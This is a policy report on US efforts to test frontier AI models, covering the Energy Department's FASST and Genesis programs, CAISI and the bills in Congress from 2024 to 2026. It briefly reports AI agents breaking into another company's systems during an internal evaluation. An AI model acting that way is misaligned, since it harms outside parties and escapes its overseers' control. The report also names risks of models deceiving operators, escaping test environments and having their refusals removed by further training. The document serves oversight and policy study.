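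The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon said NIST planned to update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. This sensible division suggests that CERT's methods carry over well to only about half of ALRT's intended work. It also shows that more than two and a half years after the committee's proposal, the government was still working out what an AI incident is.

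CERT is a poor guide to testing frontier models because it deals mainly with flaws found in products already in use. A laboratory testing whether a new model could help make a weapon has to do so before release, which requires early access to the model, computing power and specialists who can design the tests. The committee did not explain how ALRT would get any of these from companies that were free to refuse.

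## The Energy Department's FASST plan and the Genesis Mission

The rapid response team would have needed computing power and weapons specialists, and the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories already had both. In 2024 the department proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a program to make AI, including research on its dangers, a central mission of those laboratories. Congress never authorized it. In November 2025 President Trump assigned the same laboratories the Genesis Mission, which closely resembles FASST but does not include testing frontier models.

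### Testing duties under the 2023 executive order

The laboratories' work on AI testing began before FASST. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the energy secretary 270 days to draw up a plan for AI testbeds and model evaluation tools, and to start carrying it out as far as funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce information that posed nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or threats to energy supplies and other critical infrastructure. They also had to be able to assess models somewhat more capable than those already available.

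The department also had to develop guardrails against these threats, and it could do the work only for defensive purposes. That restriction makes sense because a team that learns how to get weapons advice out of a model could also use it.

The order also gave the department tasks that had little to do with testing: setting up a program to train 500 new researchers by 2025, helping build AI models for science, and opening an office to coordinate AI work across the laboratories. In September 2024 slides, the Department of Energy (2024) listed AI testbeds and an initial assessment of AI's risks to energy infrastructure among its work under the order.

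### What FASST would have done

The department announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at a technology fair in Washington. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). The department announced a roadmap on July 16 in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

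The plan had four parts, which a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), describes in detail:

- **Data:** collect the laboratories' scientific data and prepare it for training AI.
- **Computing:** build energy-efficient AI computers, and testbeds for trying out new hardware, software and algorithms.
- **Models:** develop safe and trustworthy AI models for science and national security.
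- **Applications:** adapt those models to particular scientific, energy and security problems.

FASST was mostly a plan to build and use AI. Its safety work came mainly under the third part, which included research on AI risks, reliability and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Under the same part, the department was also to develop "best-in-class" models of its own.

The department argued that no other agency had comparable resources. Jill Hruby then led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. She called the department "unique among federal agencies in the way we merge science and national security missions" in its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The Senate bill made the same case, stating that the department's laboratories employed more than 40,000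 scientists, engineers and researchers and had decades of experience with the country's most powerful computers. NNSA also held the world's foremost data on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons.

This argument is strong for testing models on nuclear topics, where evaluators may need classified knowledge to judge the answers. The supercomputers matter much more for training models than for testing them. The laboratories had no obvious advantage over the AI companies or the new AI Safety Institute in answering questions such as whether a model would deceive its users.

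### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill, S. 4664, on July 10, 2024. Their original text authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all.

Under the bill, laboratories would compete to host at least eight AI research and development centers. Each center would receive at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, with an option for another five. It would bring together teams from laboratories, universities and industry to pursue a research goal achievable within seven years. Because every center would belong to an existing laboratory, the department could have created them without founding a new FFRDC. The centers were meant to apply AI to science, energy and national security, and the bill did not require any of them to specialize in evaluation.

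Evaluation belonged to a separate AI risk program. The energy secretary would consult the defense, homeland security, intelligence and commerce agencies, and then assess and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems. The program would classify those risks, including the ability of AI to:

- produce classified information, including information about nuclear weapons;
- assist chemical, biological or radiological threats, or threats to critical infrastructure;
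- help create malicious software that endangers national security;
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals;
- act with little human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The last two items cover the loss of human control over AI, which was also Hammond's main concern. They take the program well beyond the department's traditional work on weapons.

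However, the classification was the only product the bill specifically required of the risk program. The bill set no testing schedule and did not require companies to provide their models. The original text effectively reserved at least $240 million a year for the eight centers, if Congress appropriated the full amount, and another $240 million for education and training. It reserved nothing for the risk program, so an energy secretary with little interest in evaluation could have spent very little on it and still obeyed the law.

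The Senate energy committee approved a rewritten version of the bill, which Manchin reported on November 21, 2024. It kept the centers and the risk program, and expanded the list of risks to include unforeseen dangers and vulnerability to hackers. But it removed the $2.4 billion authorization and the $30 million minimum for each center, so the often-quoted $2.4 billion applies only to the bill as introduced.

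The Senate never voted on the Department of Energy AI Act, and the last entry on FastDemocracy's page for the bill is its placement on the Senate calendar. Representatives Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici introduced a House bill that FedScoop described as similar to the Senate's. A House committee approved it by voice vote on September 25, 2024, but it went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2024, the department was still calling FASST "a proposed initiative".

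### The October 2024 memorandum

While the bill was pending, Biden gave the laboratories a more specific role in testing. His October 2024 national security memorandum divided the testing of frontier models among three agencies. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, would lead testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

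NNSA had 120 days to try to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically. It would need computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, regularly updated automated evaluations, and a system for human testers to probe models. It would also need legal agreements and secure technical channels for receiving models from companies.

Within 180 days of the memorandum, the department had to use this system to evaluate a frontier model. It had to finish the initial evaluation within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at a suitable level of classification. Testers would examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out hidden abilities. The second test matters because a model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain the knowledge, and someone who obtains the model might be able to remove the refusals.

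The department then had to report to the president within 270 days, and every year after that. Each report would summarize the tests, recommend any corrective action and assess whether the testing methods were good enough. The department would also share results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing an evaluation.

The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to jointly plan future classified biological and chemical evaluations, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Within 270 days, the Energy Department had to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run such tests.

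The memorandum was a much firmer commitment to evaluation than FASST. It named the risks, the responsible agency and the deadlines, but it did not provide new money or give NNSA power over companies. The 30-day period started only once NNSA had a model, and a developer could decline to supply one.

### What survived the change of administration

Trump took office on January 20, 2025, before even the 120-day deadline had passed. He revoked Biden's 2023 order that month, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. The laboratories kept the staff and equipment they had built up under the order, but it no longer directed them to develop testing tools.

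The status of the October 2024 memorandum is less clear. According to a House Republican Policy Committee memo, Trump also signed an order in January to revoke or revise several Biden AI policies, but that does not establish whether NNSA's testing duties ended.

Indirect evidence suggests that the memorandum's division of labor continued. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he told it to run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He also told it to work with other agencies on evaluations, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). The list omits nuclear risks, as one would expect if they still belonged to the Energy Department, but this is weak evidence because the list only gives examples. Even if NNSA still tests models, it does so under executive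 instructions that a president can withdraw.

### What the Genesis Mission orders

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Hammond had made the same comparison to argue for AI safety research, but Trump wanted to speed up scientific discovery. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the deadline as a decade.

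The energy secretary runs the mission within the department, and the president's science adviser leads it across the government. Its main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which combines the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific data and AI models. AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks by themselves, would help design experiments and automate research. The order gave the energy secretary a schedule:

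- Within 60 days, list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.
- Within 90 days, identify the computing resources available to the mission.
- Within 120 days, choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies.
- Within 240 days, review the laboratories' capacity for experiments that AI directs and robots perform.
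- Within 270 days, try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

The order does not assign anyone to evaluate frontier models for safety. Its many security rules require the department to protect classified information, vet outside users and guard the platform against cyberattacks, but none requires anyone to find out whether an AI model is dangerous. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers yearly reports on the mission's own progress, such as the platform's condition, its users and the scientific results.

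NNSA's role in the Genesis Mission shows the change of emphasis. Under the 2024 memorandum, NNSA was to test whether AI could help someone create a nuclear threat. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reported that it will now use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of American weapons components. NNSA can do both, but the nuclear-threat testing is not part of the mission.

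### How Genesis is funded

Genesis depends on money that Congress provides separately. In July 2026 the department selected its first 278 projects, with about $293 million in research funding available. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* also lists projects to find ways to separate rare earth elements and to model particle accelerators. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 18 more awards in October and puts the first-year total at 297. Some of these projects may study the reliability of AI, but the published examples are about using AI for science and engineering.

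About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The agencies are contributing data, computing and facilities as well as research funds, so the $5 billion is probably not all new money. The companies' share includes computing power and access to their AI models.

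The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is roughly a fifth of the yearly sum in the original FASST bill, although the bill's figure was an authorization and covered a somewhat different program. With no budget agreed, the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on December 11.

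Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". According to Zhang, he has also disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

### Is Genesis the successor to FASST?

One reading is that Genesis fulfilled FASST under another name. In 2024 the department wanted to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", as Utility Dive reported. It now says that Genesis is building "the world's most powerful scientific platform", in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The details are also similar:

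| | FASST, in the Senate committee's bill | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prepare scientific datasets for training AI | Combine federal, private and synthetic datasets |
| Computing | New AI computers and testbeds | Laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing |
| Models | Foundation models for science, energy and security | Scientific foundation models and AI agents |
| Organization | At least eight centers inside laboratories | One platform shared by the laboratories |
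| AI safety | Risk program and research on reliability and alignment | No evaluation of frontier models |
| Legal basis | A law that Congress did not pass | Executive order |

The other reading is that Trump kept the laboratories but dropped the safety mission. The table supports this too, since safety is the only one of FASST's main subjects with no real counterpart in the Genesis order. The administration may have left it out because CAISI was already testing AI, although CAISI's assignment covers unclassified evaluations and the laboratories' greatest advantage is in classified ones.

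The second reading is more accurate, but it exaggerates how much safety work there was to drop. Congress never funded FASST's risk program, and the laboratories' most specific testing duties came from the 2024 memorandum, which Genesis does not mention or cancel. The clearest loss is FASST's planned research on alignment, deception and autonomous behavior.

Genesis could still make a later testing program easier to set up. The department must write standard agreements for sharing models with outside partners, and it is building secure systems on which approved users can run them. An AI testing laboratory would need both. But the mission relies on companies for computing power and access to models, which could make it awkward for the department's laboratories to publish unfavorable findings about those companies' products. Several bills, including the TEST AI Act and one from Senators Josh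 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the department a role in AI testing.

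## Bills in Congress that assign AI testing to existing bodies, 2024 to 2026

While the Genesis Mission used the Energy Department's laboratories for scientific discovery, CAISI continued to test frontier models without a basis in statute. Members of Congress introduced bills to put AI testing into law. Most would assign the work to NIST, another part of the Commerce Department or the Energy Department's laboratories rather than a new laboratory. The 2024 bills made participation voluntary for companies. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and by autumn many lawmakers wanted mandatory checks on developers.

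### Testbeds shared with the national laboratories

In October 2023, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, home to the Energy Department's Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, introduced the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act. Under the bill, NIST and the Energy Department would have worked together on testbeds for trustworthy AI systems. This would have combined NIST's experience in measurement with the laboratories' computers and weapons expertise, without creating a new institution.

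In April 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have given a statutory basis to the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which the executive branch had created. The institute would have developed voluntary standards, and the government would have set up testbeds with the national laboratories to evaluate AI models.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on July 31, 2024, but they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Young reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026 as S. 3952, with Cantwell as a cosponsor. The new version would codify CAISI and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

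These bills would have improved the government's testing facilities, but a company with a worrying model could still have kept it away from them.

### A statutory basis for CAISI

The House bill to codify the institute was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in September 2024. It would have set up a center for AI advancement and reliability inside NIST. The House Science Committee approved the bill the same month, but it also lapsed in January 2025. The bill's title did not include the word "safety", which the Trump administration removed from the institute's name in June 2025.

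In June 2026, Obernolte's office published *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million for it, roughly ten times the center's regular funding for 2026.

Under the draft, CAISI would oversee voluntary standards for AI security. In addition to testing models itself, it would license independent verification organizations, which audit whether AI companies meet their obligations. Larger developers of frontier models would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage risk.

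Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that, in return, the companies would get three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state laws on the same subject. The draft exempted state laws that apply to everyone, common-law lawsuits, and rules on how people use or deploy AI. A state could therefore still punish fraud committed with a chatbot, but it would lose much of its power over how companies develop their models.

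Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would codify CAISI and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, so a center that licenses auditors or handles classified tests might fit better elsewhere. A move would also shield CAISI from cuts to NIST's budget. But companies may share information with NIST because it cannot punish them, and a move could interrupt the current work of CAISI's small staff.

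### Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory evaluations

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, and developers would have to take part. The program would work in five steps:

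1. **Coverage.** The duties apply to AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Only very large models reach that figure.
2. **Submission.** Developers give the department information about a new system before they deploy it, as FedScoop reported. The department can ask for the system's code, training data and model weights.
3. **Testing.** The department looks for weaknesses through red teaming and arranges evaluations by third parties, according to *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. It also collects data on "adverse AI incidents", which include a loss of control over a system.
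4. **Results.** The developer receives feedback. The energy secretary uses the findings to draw up a permanent evaluation framework.
5. **Refusal.** A developer that does not take part or withholds the required material may not deploy its system, and faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

The ban on deployment matters more than the fine. At $1 million a day, the fine comes to $365 million a year, less than the cost of one of the billion-dollar training runs that Blair and Hague already expected in 2023. A company might accept the fine as a business expense, but it could not lawfully earn anything from a model it was not allowed to release.

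The bill bars developers from deploying a model if they fail to cooperate with the program, but a cooperative developer could still release a model that did badly in testing. Congress would later have to consider a permanent framework, which would address whether a bad result should block release. This approach is cautious, since there is no agreement yet on which test results should disqualify a model, but the first version of the program might find a serious danger and have no power to stop the release.

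As with FASST, the Energy Department's laboratories are best suited to testing AI for nuclear risks. But Hawley's bill also covers risks to public safety and civil liberties, and he mentioned labor protections when he introduced it. The laboratories have no special knowledge of those subjects, so they would have to hire people who do or rely on the third parties.

A check before deployment can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation and used a model the company had not released. A law aimed at such cases would have to cover how companies develop and test models internally.

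Hawley and Blumenthal nevertheless used the incident to press congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week election recess.

### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

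Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in July 2026. The draft had CAISI license the verification organizations, but the bill assigns this to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, a more senior official with more ways to make companies comply.

Large frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the under secretary, along with any catastrophic risk from their models, including models that only their own staff use. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessments. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office. The US attorney general could enforce the act, as could state attorneys general who opted into the reporting system.

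If a company's work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply to a case like the Hugging Face attack if the government learned of the danger in time.

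The FRONTIER Act is weaker on model testing. *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's risk framework, governance and monitoring are adequate. A verifier could do that well and still learn little about what a particular model can do, because a company with excellent written procedures may still run tests that miss a dangerous ability. The laboratory proposals emphasize direct access to models for this reason.

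Having each developer hire its own verifier also creates a conflict of interest. A verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and because there are only a handful of very large developers, losing one would hurt its business. Government licensing could reduce this problem, since a verifier that missed obvious dangers could lose its license. But the licensing officials, like the sponsor of an FFRDC, would need enough expertise to recognize poor work.

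By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its two main sponsors then disagreed over preempting state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the bill.

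Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the new bill text by November 26.

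### The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. By September 10, AI companies and advocacy groups had commented on a draft, Semafor reported, but the senators had not released it. Public information about the bill comes mostly from unnamed aides and lobbyists, and the terms may have changed since.

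The plan centered on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, as Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on September 11. A company could challenge a block in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

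Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable care, and could send government auditors to test its products. That would give the government a more direct role than the FRONTIER Act does, because officials would not have to rely on an examiner hired by the company. CAISI would be the obvious source of auditors, but it would need many more staff to inspect several companies regularly and defend its findings in court.

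Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" precautions, and the answer would decide whether the auditors enforced a demanding standard or confirmed what companies already do. Without an agreed standard, each attempt to block a model could turn into a long argument between experts. A laboratory that developed accepted tests would make this kind of law much easier to apply.

President Trump said in September that existing laws were sufficient, suggesting he would not sign such a bill. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package. In November Cruz said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

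### Cantwell's six points

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Thune negotiations, though Reuters reported that she had commented on the legislation. On October 7 she published a framework of her own, which her staff said could develop into more than one bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists its six areas:

- federal safety standards;
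- continuous testing and independent audits;
- transparency and accountability;
- partnerships between government and industry, especially on defenses against cyberattacks;
- protection for children and workers, and human oversight of important decisions;
- international cooperation led by the United States.

NIST would write standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm and update them as the risks changed. Government and outside experts would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before releasing them. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they needed.

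A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may require national security experts, while an outside organization might be able to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division makes good use of each group's knowledge, much as Biden's 2024 memorandum did. Some agency would still have to combine the results, because a model that can both deceive its operators and design a weapon is more worrying than either finding alone suggests.

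In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the choice of NIST because its guidance is usually voluntary and flexible. That may be too optimistic, since both Cato and Cantwell's staff present the plan as an outline. Cantwell wants developers to meet federal safeguards before release, and her aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties as possible ways to enforce them. If Congress attached such penalties to NIST's standards, the standards would no longer be voluntary. Cato also regretted that the framework did not address the differences among state laws, the issue that divided Trahan and Obernolte.

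Cantwell's framework shows how far the debate had moved, since she had cosponsored voluntary testing standards only eight months earlier. It became more important when her party won the November elections, because she could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January.

### The unsigned framework of November

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, has no named author. It reads like a political platform, but it doesn't identify a legislator who would turn it into a bill. Its main idea is to treat AI as the government treats nuclear material and dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for greater hazards.

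NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Specialists would define the danger directly, whereas Hammond's risk tiers relied heavily on computing power.

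That approach is better in principle but much harder to carry out. The Energy Department can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, but there is no comparable measure of a model's ability to deceive people or plan an attack. Six months also looks very short, given that NIST was still separating different kinds of AI incident in May 2026.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. They would not depend on the company for their pay, and they could see a model long before its release. A common worry about embedded examiners is that they may become too friendly with the people they work beside, so the government would have to rotate them or have others check their work.

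The remaining part covers military and intelligence AI. High-risk systems would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before use, as new weapons do. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests and serious incidents. Those that knowingly hid serious risks or misrepresented a system's safety could face civil liability. According to the framework, protections written for makers of traditional military equipment can currently shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen.

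The framework contains no budget or bill text. Each agency would contribute its own expertise and resources, which would avoid a new appropriation at first but leave the examiners competing with the agencies' other work for those resources. The framework does not specify which agency would employ the examiners. A laboratory could train them and develop their tests, but the framework does not propose one.

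### House plans after the elections

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill on November 19, the same day as Trahan's revision. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also set civil penalties for violations and create emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three were still asking experts for advice on the bill's text.

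Senator Mark Warner had used the same short name, the SAFE AI Act, in July for a different proposal. It would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass their safety controls. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that Warner and two other Democrats introduced the AI Risk Management and Security Act in September. The same month, two House members proposed the narrower Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop ways for organizations to find, track and control AI agents.

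Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, was drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July with Republican Nathaniel Moran. That bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, and it would set fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

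Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's definitions might have excluded that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model. An evaluation law with similar limits would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

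More than two dozen House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. They plan to respond rapidly to AI failures, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find the causes and advise Congress. The caucus has no laboratory in which to reproduce a failure. In 2023, NAIAC had wanted a rapid response team to provide a similar service, but with technical staff in an established research center.

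### Proposals for a new agency

A few progressives went further and called for a new regulator rather than a laboratory. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until the government established an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposed an independent AI safety agency and a similar ban. Such an agency would need people who could tell whether a system exceeded the legal limit, so it would soon face the same choice between building a laboratory and using someone else's.

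### Where the plans stood at the end of November

The table compares the main plans by who would do the work and whether companies could refuse.

| Plan | Who would test or check | Could a covered developer refuse? | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act of 2023 | NIST and the Energy Department | Yes | Lapsed January 2025 after committee approval |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI, with the national laboratories in the 2024 version | Yes | Reintroduced February 2026 |
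| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | New center in NIST | Yes | Lapsed January 2025 after committee approval |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | No | Sponsors requested a vote, September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and licensed auditors | Larger developers would have mandatory duties | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers under a Commerce official | No, for very large developers | Trahan revising it, November 2026 |
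| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Commerce Department auditors | No | No public text |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers, using NIST standards | No | Principles only |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | No | No bill |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's SAFE AI Act | Outside checks with federal oversight | No | Outline, November 2026 |

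Congress could also put AI provisions into the annual defense authorization bill. In November the main dispute over AI in the fiscal 2027 bill was about exports of advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. This leaves open whether the bill's other sections would support AI testing or a new research center.

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants strong requirements for third-party evaluations, has proposed a select committee to bring the competing AI plans together. Cruz opposes taking AI away from existing committees, and some incoming Democratic chairs have been reluctant to endorse the proposal.

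## A national center inside the Commerce Department: the CAISI+ proposal of 2025

Several of the bills in Congress would give CAISI new duties. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already proposed a much larger version of the office, which he called CAISI+. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes what CAISI+ might do and cost. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published it on June 11, 2025, the month the office got the name CAISI.

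The plan was one of six memos from a six-month, part-time fellowship on AI safety. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced them as a set. The CAISI+ memo credits only an unnamed fellow, but FAS lists it on O'Brien's page.

O'Brien thought the government could not independently evaluate the most advanced models or respond to an emergency involving one. Testers had recently been unable to rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon. CAISI had about a tenth of its British counterpart's budget, and NIST's offices were reportedly "crumbling". He did not think companies' reports about themselves could make up for this lack of capacity.

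### Evaluation, emergencies and research

CAISI+ would have divisions for evaluations, emergency response and research. The evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, possible use in weapons, and hostile behavior such as deceiving people or seeking power. CAISI already did some of this testing, so this part of the plan was mostly an expansion.

The emergency role was new. By law, the director would become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for security decisions. The director could:

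- add an assessment of an imminent AI threat to the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence;
- call an emergency meeting of the NSC committees on which cabinet secretaries or their deputies sit;
- alert the national security adviser directly;
- issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" through the NSC's emergency channels.

These would be unusual privileges for the head of an office inside NIST. Presidents normally decide how the NSC's committees work, so a statute might not give the director much influence over a president who preferred other advisers. The director also could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

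The research division would study alignment, security and ways to keep AI systems under human control. O'Brien argued that this would help industry too, because a catastrophic accident could devastate the AI business, much as Three Mile Island set back nuclear power in 1979. He hoped that NIST's safety tests would become as trusted as its encryption standards. That will be difficult, because cryptographers can define fairly precisely what it means to break a code, while AI researchers have no comparable definition of a safe model.

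O'Brien left compulsory powers for later study. The White House would examine whether existing laws were adequate, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It would then tell Congress about any gaps. New powers might include access to models for testing, oversight of large computing facilities, and subpoenas like those the National Transportation Safety Board uses to investigate crashes. Until Congress acted, CAISI+ would depend on voluntary agreements, as CAISI does.

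### A small, highly secure computing cluster

Some evaluations require testers to have a model's weights and run it on their own computers. A government computer that held the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, especially if it were also used for tests involving nuclear weapons design.

O'Brien therefore wanted the main facility to reach security level 5 (SL-5), the highest on a scale that the research organization RAND developed for protecting model weights. A facility at this level should withstand determined attacks by the most capable foreign governments. He cited the consulting firm Gladstone AI, whose researchers thought no existing data center or AI company was secure enough. The government would need new security research before it could build the facility. The facility would also have an air gap like the one in Hammond's plan.

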